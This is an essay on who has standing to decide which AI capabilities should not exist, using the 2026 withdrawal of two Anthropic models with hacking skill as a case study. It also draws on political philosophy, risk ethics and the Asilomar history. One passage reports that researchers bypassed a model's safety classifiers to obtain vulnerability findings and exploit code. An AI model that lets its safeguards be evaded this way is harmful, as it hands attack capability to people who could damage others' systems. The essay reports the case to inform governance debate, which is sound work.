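# Who has legitimate standing to decide which AI capabilities should not exist

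## What is being decided, and what would give anyone the right to decide it?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in software. Some capabilities may be so dangerous that they should not exist. A prohibition is a decision that nobody should develop such a capability and that any developer who already has one should remove it. The issue comes up mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, which affect people who have never dealt with those companies. The human-rights institute IHRB, in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), complained that control over frontier AI sits with a few firms "and an even smaller number of people within them".

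Four groups have a plausible claim to decide which AI capabilities should not exist: scientific experts, AI companies and their customers, elected governments, and ordinary citizens picked by lot to study the question together. To compare their claims, we need to be clear about what is being decided and what a right to decide it would consist of.

### Four decisions about one capability

People who want to stop a dangerous capability may mean any of four decisions: banning a use of it, withdrawing it after release, developing it without releasing it, or never developing it. Arguments get muddled when they switch between these. Only never developing the capability, or later removing it from every copy of a model that has it, amounts to a prohibition, because under the weaker measures somebody still has it.

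Finding and exploiting software flaws shows the difference well. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the working attack. During 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, faced all four decisions about this skill.

On June 9 Anthropic released a single underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had banned a use through its own rules. Fable 5 still had the cyber capabilities behind the filter, so Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was an understandable mistake. Laws can ban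 uses too. The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices does so, and ordinary computer-crime law forbids breaking into a network with any tool.

Anthropic withdrew both versions three days later. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on both versions, citing security concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

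The underlying model still existed during the withdrawal. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration exploit. The withdrawal therefore took two products off the market without removing the capability to exploit the flaws in question.

Anthropic had already developed a model without releasing it publicly. In April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

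The company has also gone part of the way towards never developing the skill. While training Opus 4.7, the first model it released after Mythos Preview, it experimented with reducing hacking ability, ITPro reported. With Opus 5, in July, it deliberately left cyber tasks out of the training, but the model developed the skill anyway. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* attributed this to the model's greater general capability. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, but produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5.

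"Should not exist" is a hard demand to make of a general-purpose model. A ban on a nerve agent can name the substance, but hacking skill in a language model is not an obvious separate part that a developer could decline to build. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they never explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

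The capability also arrived quickly. The earlier Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Only a month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A body responsible for prohibiting dangerous capabilities would have had little evidence to act on in March, and by April the model was finished. It could perhaps have acted on the trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked these skills since 2023, and in two years it saw the best models go from barely managing beginner-level tasks to carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. But acting on the trend would have meant prohibiting a capability that nobody had yet seen.

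According to Carlini and colleagues, the same improvements that make the model better at exploiting flaws make it better at patching them. A prohibition would therefore also take a repair tool away from the people who maintain the world's software. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but concede that attackers might have it in the short run. A narrower prohibition may be possible, since the ability to find flaws and the ability to exploit them diverged in the Opus 5 results. How much of that gap came from the missing training is unclear, because Mythos 5 is also the stronger model overall. For now, a decision never to develop this skill probably means either limiting general ability or trying to remove the skill from a model as it emerges.

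### Standing, power, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to impose a decision. Authority is the right to make a decision that others have a duty to respect. Legitimacy is what justifies a decision-maker's authority. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what that is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys the dispute. Authority has perceived legitimacy when people believe it is justified. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this descriptive sense. Standing is a recognised claim to take part in a decision or to make it. For example, a neighbour can have standing to object at a planning hearing without having the authority to decide the outcome.

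The philosopher John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so a legitimate institution can make an unjust decision. If he was right, a person can think a prohibition foolish and still accept that the right people made it. Some philosophers deny that legitimate authority always creates a duty to obey. The view that it always does suits prohibitions better, because a rule against building something achieves little if developers are free to ignore it.

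The June export controls show the difference between power and authority. The Commerce Department clearly had the power to make two of the world's most capable AI models unavailable, but its authority to do so was less clear. Six days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for the department's legal basis, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that the order fitted export law badly. The rules apply to the "release" of technology, and the responsible bureau had itself taken the position that potential access alone is not release. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of that bureau told a congressional committee that no interagency review had taken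 place and that none was required.

Even if a court had found the order lawful, a software firm in Lisbon that lost its access would have had no say in it, although the order targeted people like its staff. Whether the firm should have had a say is a question of standing, which a ruling on legality would not settle. Anthropic complied in any case. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a body has de facto authority when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has a right to rule, whether or not it does.

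The public can come to see a decision-maker as illegitimate even when it performs well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2026), gives the example of social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise. The public still came to question why a few firms should set the rules. An AI company could face the same complaint even if it made every decision about dangerous capabilities correctly.

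### Three tests

Most proposals justify authority over a capability by the quality of the decisions, the fairness of the procedure, or the chance to contest the result. Many philosophers combine these justifications.

Instrumentalists care only about the quality of decisions. In Joseph Raz's version of this view, a body normally has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement. A hospital manager who cannot assess an exploit, for example, might well do better to accept a competent body's ruling on it. The test can favour elections as well as experts, since Amartya Sen found that democracies prevent famines. It is hard to apply to prohibitions because if nobody builds a capability, nobody can check what damage it would have done or repaired.

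Pure proceduralists argue that people will keep disagreeing about which outcomes are good, so a decision's legitimacy can come only from a fair way of settling the disagreement. David Estlund objected that tossing a coin is fair too. Proceduralists usually answer that democratic procedures are fair in a special way, because they publicly treat people as equals. For a decision about AI, fairness would depend at least on who takes part, what information they get, and whether the same rule applies to every developer.

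Contestability matters to the people who must live with a decision. Abiri asks for a "credible second look", meaning a challenge that people can actually bring, an impartial reviewer, and a remedy that works. He draws on research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority gives reasons they can understand. The June controls got a second look of a sort during two weeks of work between Anthropic and the government, but the firm in Lisbon had no way to take part. A decision never to develop something is even harder to contest, because most of the people who would have benefited will never know it.

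### Four accounts of who should decide

On the expert account, the right to decide belongs to those who know most about the matter and can act on what they know. Plato's *Republic* is the classic statement of this view. For AI, the experts would be scientists, engineers and security specialists.

The market account starts from ownership and voluntary exchange. Developers may choose what to build with their own resources, and customers, investors and insurers constrain them by paying or refusing to pay. No single body has to approve the outcome.

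Elections offer a different basis for the right to decide. On this view, a prohibition binds people because representatives they chose by equal votes enacted it, and because voters can later remove those representatives.

Deliberative democrats hold that legitimacy comes from public reasoning among equals, and that a vote without such reasoning is not enough. A whole population cannot easily study exploit development, so one version of this view gives the task to a smaller group chosen by lot.

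### Kinds of citizens' panel

A citizens' panel, which scholars call a "mini-public", is a group of ordinary people selected to learn about a public question and deliberate on it. Organisers choose the members by sortition, a draw by lot that they usually adjust so that the group resembles the population. In one common procedure, they post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then draw the panel from those who accept, balancing it by demographic traits.

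The formats differ a good deal in size and length. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter written for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, drew averages from 289 cases that public authorities had commissioned:

| Format | Average members per panel | Average days of meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed recommendations |
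| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | Recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | Recommendations, normally by consensus |
| Planning cell | 24 | 3.2 | Citizens' report |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Opinions before and after |

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that assessed new technologies, devised the consensus conference in 1987. In the Danish format, 12 to 16 lay people prepare over two weekends, then question experts in public and write a report they agree on. Česnulaitytė describes a shorter version with one preparatory weekend.

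A citizens' assembly is larger, commonly 40 to 150 people. It meets over several days or weekends and votes on its recommendations, often adding a minority report. The very long average in the table rests on only six cases, because Česnulaitytė classified as juries five smaller events that were called assemblies. A citizens' jury goes through the same stages of learning, deliberation and recommendation in less time. Planning cells, invented in Germany, usually consist of several groups that meet in parallel and talk without a facilitator.

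The deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in 1988, is instead meant to measure how opinion changes. A random sample of people answers a survey, receives a balanced briefing, questions experts, talks in small groups, and answers the survey again, without having to agree on anything.

Most of these formats produce advice. The members acquire standing, and the government that convened them usually keeps the authority to decide.

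## Whose agreement is needed to build a capability, and whose to forbid it?

Before considering any particular AI capability, anyone who claims authority over them, from a ministry to a citizens' panel, has to decide whose views count, because those taking part never include everyone with a stake. They also have to set a default for whether developers may build a capability while people still disagree about it, since developers will either be building it or not in the meantime.

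Suppose a company wants to train a model that could help users design new viruses, and its government does not object. The model might speed up vaccine research, but it might also help someone start a pandemic, which would cross borders within days and could leave the next generation poorer and sicker.

### Who counts

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is valuable because people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. On this principle, foreigners have a claim to a say over the virus model, but at present they have no way to press it. Fung and Gray, in their introduction to a collection of essays on the principle, point out that a democracy organised by territory gives outsiders no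 way to protect their interests, however deeply its decisions affect them.

The principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the government decides, but somebody has to choose the voters first. The virus model puts billions of people at risk if the government permits it, but endangers nobody abroad if the government forbids it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a solution in 2007 and restated it in *Democratically Binding* (2011). He would include everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He accepts that this would let everyone in the world vote on everything. He thinks including people with no stake does no harm, because if people vote on their interests, those with no stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out.

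Giving everyone in the world a vote is less strange for decisions about pandemics than for decisions about bus routes. Still, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* fairly objects that Goodin's reading, though the only coherent one, leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. The paper also questions whether votes should be equal if people get a say because of their interests. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, some supporters of the principle do want influence to be proportional to stakes. That would require measuring the stakes, which is guesswork for a capability that nobody has built.

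The main rival to the all-affected principle gives a say to everyone who is coerced. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) starts from the value of personal autonomy. Coercion always subjects one person to another's will, even when it leaves that person with plenty of good options. A democratic state must therefore justify its coercive power to everyone it coerces, through institutions in which they can take part. Border police coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a say in border policy. Abizadeh relies on this narrower principle because his argument does not need the all-affected principle, which he does not reject.

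The coercion principle gives a lopsided result for dangerous capabilities, because it can give foreigners a say over a decision to forbid them but not over a decision to permit them. If a government forbids the virus model and enforces the rule against laboratories abroad, it coerces the researchers who lose the tool, so they have a claim to a say. If it permits the model, it lets a company expose those researchers and their neighbours to the risk of a pandemic, but it coerces none of them, so the principle gives them no such claim.

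Critics would narrow the principle further. David Miller argued that immigration controls prevent people from doing one particular thing without coercing them. On that distinction, the Lisbon software firm that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would probably have no complaint. Abizadeh replied to Miller in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* would require democratic legitimation only for people involuntarily and indefinitely subject to coercion. That rule would cover a permanent worldwide prohibition but not the June controls, which lasted less than three weeks.

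None of this helps the neighbours, but Abizadeh's own starting point might. He follows Joseph Raz in holding that an autonomous life requires certain mental capacities, an adequate range of options and independence from other people's will. A pandemic can destroy the first two. Abizadeh treats coercion as special because, unlike a natural disaster, it results from somebody's choice. But a pandemic that began with a model a company chose to build would also result from somebody's choice, so the reasons for giving people a say over coercion seem to support a say over grave risks too. For dangers that cross borders, the all-affected principle is the better guide, even though nobody has a good way of putting it into practice.

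Governments mostly ignore both principles and take the existing citizenry as given. Goodin objects that, on this view, a country that gave the vote to one person in a thousand would be no less democratic than one with universal suffrage. The existing citizens also can't make themselves the rightful voters by holding a vote, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in it, and so on without end.

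People not yet born cannot vote under any of these views. Guardians can speak for the near future, as parents do for their children. Goodin doubts that this works over 300 years. By then, each person alive today may have hundreds of descendants, and each descendant may have hundreds of ancestors from today, none of whom feels much personal responsibility. He concludes that the interests of future people limit what today's majorities may legitimately do, and he suggests that a Commissioner for the Future could enforce those limits. These interests count both for and against the virus model, because future people would suffer from the pandemic and benefit from the vaccines.

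### Does building need consent?

One argument is that a company needs people's consent to build the virus model but not to refrain, because building it exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, while refraining leaves them as they were. The premise has respectable support. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers recognise a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. *The perpetual technological cage* adds a fairness objection, arguing that unless the world agrees to the development of superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms every human at most intellectual tasks), everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

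Taken strictly, the argument forbids almost everything, since any resident of a town could veto anyone else's driving there. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "a society of stalemates". *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two repairs. One is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Robert Nozick had already seen a difficulty with this. If stealing a pin violates someone's rights, then a harm that is certain can violate rights however small it is, and it is hard to see why a harm that is only probable should have to reach a minimum size. The other repair is to stop treating the right as absolute.

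The encyclopedia entry takes the second approach. People have a right against risk, but others may override it when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, and in exchange they all get to drive. The virus model does badly on this test, because only a few companies could build it and most of the people it endangers could never impose a comparable risk in return. It might do better if vaccines reached those people cheaply and the company had to pay for any damage. The test is more usable than a requirement of unanimous consent, although someone still has to judge whether the exchange is fair.

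The consent argument also blurs the difference between refraining from building a capability and forbidding others to build it. A company needs nobody's permission to refrain, but a government that stops every other company from building uses force, and the people it affects can reasonably ask for a justification. The most detailed plan for a worldwide prohibition gives an idea of how much force might be involved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and restrict research. The researchers concede that their plan would forgo beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and create openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries more risk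 of authoritarianism. Under the full draft of the agreement (2025), member states could as a last resort use military action to destroy AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. People in those countries would have a claim to a say under both the coercion principle and the all-affected principle.

Forbidding a capability can also lead to deaths. If the virus model would have produced a vaccine two years sooner, the deaths in those two years count against forbidding it, even though nobody will ever be able to identify the victims.

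Comparing expected deaths may not settle whether to prohibit the virus model. The encyclopedia entry compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The first has twice the expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005), but many people would still choose it to avoid risking the larger disaster, and the entry treats that choice as morally reasonable. Someone who thinks this way can favour prohibiting the model even if they believe it would probably prevent more deaths than it caused.

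International law already somewhat favours caution. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may, and often should, act against a danger to health or the environment when scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect it but cannot yet prove it exists. This lowers the burden of proof for a prohibition but does not remove it. The trend in AI hacking skill before April 2026 might have met this standard if anyone had applied it to software.

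### One developer is enough

The default matters more when several developers can build the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the temperature drops for everyone. That country need not be selfish or especially careless. When enough parties judge independently, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, and it is likely to be too optimistic.

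If each of n actors independently has a probability p of wrongly proceeding, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five actors who are each wrong 10% of the time, that is 41%. Bostrom and his co-authors also let p depend on how bad the project is. In their model, each actor estimates the project's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and proceeds if the estimate is positive. When the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four actors proceeds is about 50%.

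"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that when any one of several actors could go ahead with a project alone, each should hold back more than its own judgement suggests. An actor could ask how good the project would look if everyone else had judged it worse, or the whole group could vote and abide by the majority.

The 41% figure holds only if the actors' mistakes are independent. Five AI companies that rely on the same safety tests tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure towards 10%. Competition raises it, because a company that fears losing customers may proceed even when it suspects the capability is harmful.

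Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a historical objection, that much of what people now call progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, adds Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress everywhere. But it makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, which it accepts warrant particular caution, and that exception surely covers the virus model.

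It is tempting to conclude that every affected body should have a veto. The same arithmetic counts against that. If five bodies can each block a capability and each wrongly objects to a useful one 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues call the two situations "formally equivalent" and point to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. For five independent bodies that are wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the rules compare as follows:

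| Rule | Chance of building a harmful capability | Chance of forbidding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting produces the fewest mistakes, but a veto can be the better rule if mistakes in one direction are much worse. If harmful and useful capabilities are equally common, a veto is better only when wrongly building something is more than about 47 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. The ratio may well be that high for a model that could start a pandemic, but that is much less plausible for a model that finds software flaws and can also help repair them.

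A vote also brings back the question of who should have a say. Bostrom and colleagues first suggest a vote among those capable of carrying out the project, who are at least easy to identify. But they note that this skews the result, because an actor that thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means. In AI, a company that declined on principle to work on virus design would have no vote, leaving the decision to the companies that went ahead. They also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, and excluding any actor that means to proceed whatever the outcome, but they leave these questions open.

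### Undoing a mistake

The harm from a mistake depends greatly on whether anyone can undo it. A government can lift a prohibition next year, and the world will have lost a year's benefits. If a company publishes the virus model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the builders. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Even then, someone could have stolen a copy or used the model before its withdrawal.

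Prohibitions are not perfectly reversible either, since lifting one cannot help patients who died waiting for a treatment it delayed. A prohibition also does not stop the technology from advancing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1/240 of the computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well.

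Expiry dates are one way to keep a prohibition from staying in force after the reasons for it are gone. Goodin argues on democratic grounds that each generation must be free to make its own laws, so no electorate may bind a later one. A prohibition that later voters could not lift would violate this principle, and a capability whose effects they could not undo would violate it more seriously.

An expiry date means that a prohibition's supporters must eventually persuade others to renew it, although until then the people who want to build must persuade others to lift it. The draft agreement uses a short expiry for emergencies. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of its technical body could tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Either country could block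 approval, however strong the evidence for the stricter limit.

Scher and colleagues want the agreement as a whole to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They argue that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and that leaders could always end a longer one early. Expiry dates probably suit emergency orders, which a few people make quickly and with little evidence. A fixed review date seems safer for a prohibition that has been properly debated, because later voters still get to decide, but the rule stays in force unless the reviewers lift it.

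### Two conditions that nobody can certify

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised the statement. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the initial signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

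The statement is a prohibition that puts the burden of proof on the builders, although Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Scientists and the public must both approve before anyone may build, so each has a veto. If each wrongly withheld approval from 10% of safe projects, independently, together they would block 19% of them. The signatories would presumably accept that, given what they fear would follow from approving an unsafe project.

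Someone must also decide which systems the prohibition covers. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the threshold in the Statement's preamble is "essentially all". A system could meet Hardin's definition years before it meets the Statement's.

No existing body could certify a scientific consensus with authority. An academy or an international panel could report how far experts agree, but someone would have to choose its members, decide whether to include company researchers and set the share that must agree for a consensus to count as "broad". Experts are a long way from agreement now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Whether someone will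 build superintelligence safely also depends on who does it and under what pressure, which computer scientists have no special knowledge of. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions that are easier to check, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Public buy-in is even harder to establish. The institute published a US poll alongside the Statement, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because a person can want some regulation and also want to get there first. Polls also measure opinion only at the time they are taken, mostly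 among people who have not studied the question, and this one covered a single country. Under the all-affected principle, the relevant public is the whole world, but there is no world parliament, and a global assembly has only been proposed. A national legislature could certify only the buy-in of its own voters.

The poll also suggests that the two conditions may not be independent. If many of the 64% would drop their objection once scientists agreed, meeting the first condition would largely meet the second, and the scientists would be making most of the decision.

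## Should scientists and engineers decide?

The Statement on Superintelligence would give scientists one of two vetoes. A simpler arrangement would leave the whole decision to scientists and the engineers who build and test the systems, because few other people can tell what a new model makes possible.

### The case for obeying experts

The best philosophical support for letting scientists and engineers decide comes from Joseph Raz's test of authority. Under this test, a body has authority over people if they would do better by obeying it than by trusting their own judgement. Raz calls this the "service conception" of authority in *The Problem of Authority*, because rulers earn authority by being useful to the people who obey them.

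*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) sets out how the argument would apply to experts. Suppose a security institute judges more reliably than an AI company whether a model's hacking skill will lead to attacks on hospitals. The company already has a duty not to endanger patients, so it has a reason to take permissible steps that help it fulfil that duty. Obeying the institute is one such step, so the company has a reason to follow the institute's rulings and set aside its own view.

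The argument works only if the company obeys even when it disagrees. If the institute is right 90% of the time and the company 70%, a company that obeyed only when it agreed would still be right 70% of the time.

In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Dahl examined a broader version of the idea, which he called guardianship. Guardians would need to understand what is morally right, know how to bring it about, and want the public good more than their own. Plato and Confucius held versions of this view, and Lenin gave the guardians' role to the Communist Party.

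Dahl opposed guardianship, or rule by a specially qualified few, but he used nuclear weapons policy to test the idea because he thought the case for it was at least as strong there as anywhere else. Few subjects are as complex, and no other could lead to as many deaths. A defender of guardianship could make much the same case for AI today. One Anthropic model was so much better at hacking than the model before it that no legislature could have kept up.

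### What makes an expert the boss?

David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people are more likely than most to find the good ones, but he denies that this gives them any right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In an example from the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a dietitian may know better than her relatives what they should eat without having any right to make them eat it.

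Estlund explained his reasoning in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more votes. He argued that even someone who trusts economists should see that other reasonable citizens might not, perhaps because they suspect that economists share a bias that outweighs what they know. Estlund holds that forcing people to obey requires a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and "the economists know best" fails that test. Caplan answered that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), and said he meant his question seriously, because in some cases it has a good answer.

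Much depends on who counts as reasonable, and Viehoff cites critics who doubt that anyone can decide this in a principled way. If people who dismiss all evidence about AI hacking count as reasonable, no body could ever justify a prohibition to every reasonable person. A
 definition that excludes them might also exclude most people who distrust the experts, and then the experts could rule after all.

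Viehoff's own objection, which avoids this problem, is that obeying experts helps people only if they can pick out the right experts. Someone who cannot judge an exploit may be no better at identifying the people who can. In politics, citizens usually disagree about which experts to trust, so no single expert has authority over all of them.

That objection is weaker against a prohibition on an AI capability, because the people who would have to obey are mostly developers, who know the field and can tell a competent tester from a fraud. But their knowledge creates a different problem for Raz's argument. On Viehoff's definition, a body is expert for someone only if it judges more reliably than that person, and an AI company's engineers often know more about their own model than any outsider. The argument can still hold if competition distorts the company's judgement, because an institute that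 knew less but had nothing to sell might well be right more often.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. A chess novice would play better by obeying a grandmaster but has no duty to do so. The example makes the objection look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bad decision about hacking tools, unlike a bad chess move, hurts people other than the one who makes it. Still, it shows that advice is not binding merely because following it would be beneficial.

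### Splitting a decision into facts and values

Dahl's objection holds even if everybody agrees on who the experts are. Suppose the decision is whether to forbid AI that can exploit software flaws, and the experts agree on every fact. In this example, whose figures are invented, the capability would save the world $10 billion a year because defenders would find and patch flaws sooner. Each year there would also be a 1% chance that attackers used it to do $500 billion of damage, perhaps by shutting down a power grid for weeks. The expected annual loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which is half the gain.

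Someone who cares only about the average result would allow the capability, but someone who thinks a dollar lost in a catastrophe matters more than twice as much as a dollar saved in an ordinary year would forbid it. The second view is sensible, since weeks without electricity would kill people, and many of them might live in countries that gained little from the patches. Security engineers can supply the 1% and the $500 billion, but they aren't trained to judge how heavily to weigh a catastrophe.

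Real estimates would be vaguer. If the experts could say only that the chance was between 0.5% and 5%, the expected loss would be between $2.5 billion and $25 billion, and even a person who cared only about averages would not know what to do. Acting on the higher figure would be a choice about how cautious to be. Dahl thought that the experts' advantage disappears when uncertainty is combined with a conflict of values.

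He also pointed out that experts are no more consistent about risk than other people. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were told that a disease would kill 600 people unless the authorities acted. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people chose the first. When the same two programmes were described by how many people would die, most chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. This undermines the idea that specialists have a skill in accepting risks that the rest of us lack, though it gives lay people no better claim than experts, since their judgement was just as inconsistent.

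Facts can still settle a case in practice. If the chance of the $500 billion attack were 50% a year, hardly anybody would favour the capability, whatever their values, and the engineers' estimate would in effect be the decision. The political scientist Bruce Gilley has proposed something similar, giving highly technical problems to experts and leaving technically uncertain ones to democracy. Ryan, in *“Technocracy,” democracy ... and corruption and trust*, argues that sorting problems this way will not work. With AI, one reason may be that somebody would have to decide whether a capability was still uncertain, and experts who declared it certain would be giving themselves the decision.

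### The biologists at Asilomar

Molecular biologists once made a decision like this themselves. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. Although they knew of nobody who had been harmed, they asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone can tell, laboratories around the world complied.

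About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. A few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists also attended. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on accidents. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent an open letter asking for wider participation, including by the laboratory workers who would be harmed first in an accident, but the scientists at the meeting made the decisions among themselves.

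They replaced the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A short list of experiments stayed on hold, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Only a handful of participants voted against the rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Private companies were free to ignore the NIH rules. Congress considered several bills that would have regulated everyone, but it passed none.

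The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then many biologists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Nobody has since documented an outbreak caused by recombinant DNA research, and the technique gave diabetics human insulin in 1982. The experts seem to have got the narrow question of accidents about right, because they acted before anyone was hurt and gave up restrictions that turned out to be unnecessary.

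Historians have been more critical of how scientists regulated recombinant DNA research. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the evidence of safety covered only some of the hazards, and that scientific and commercial competition was a major reason the controls were relaxed. J. Benjamin Hurlbut has criticised the later use of Asilomar as a model because it lets scientists decide which questions about a technology the public may ask. Senator Edward Kennedy made a similar criticism in 1975, calling the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

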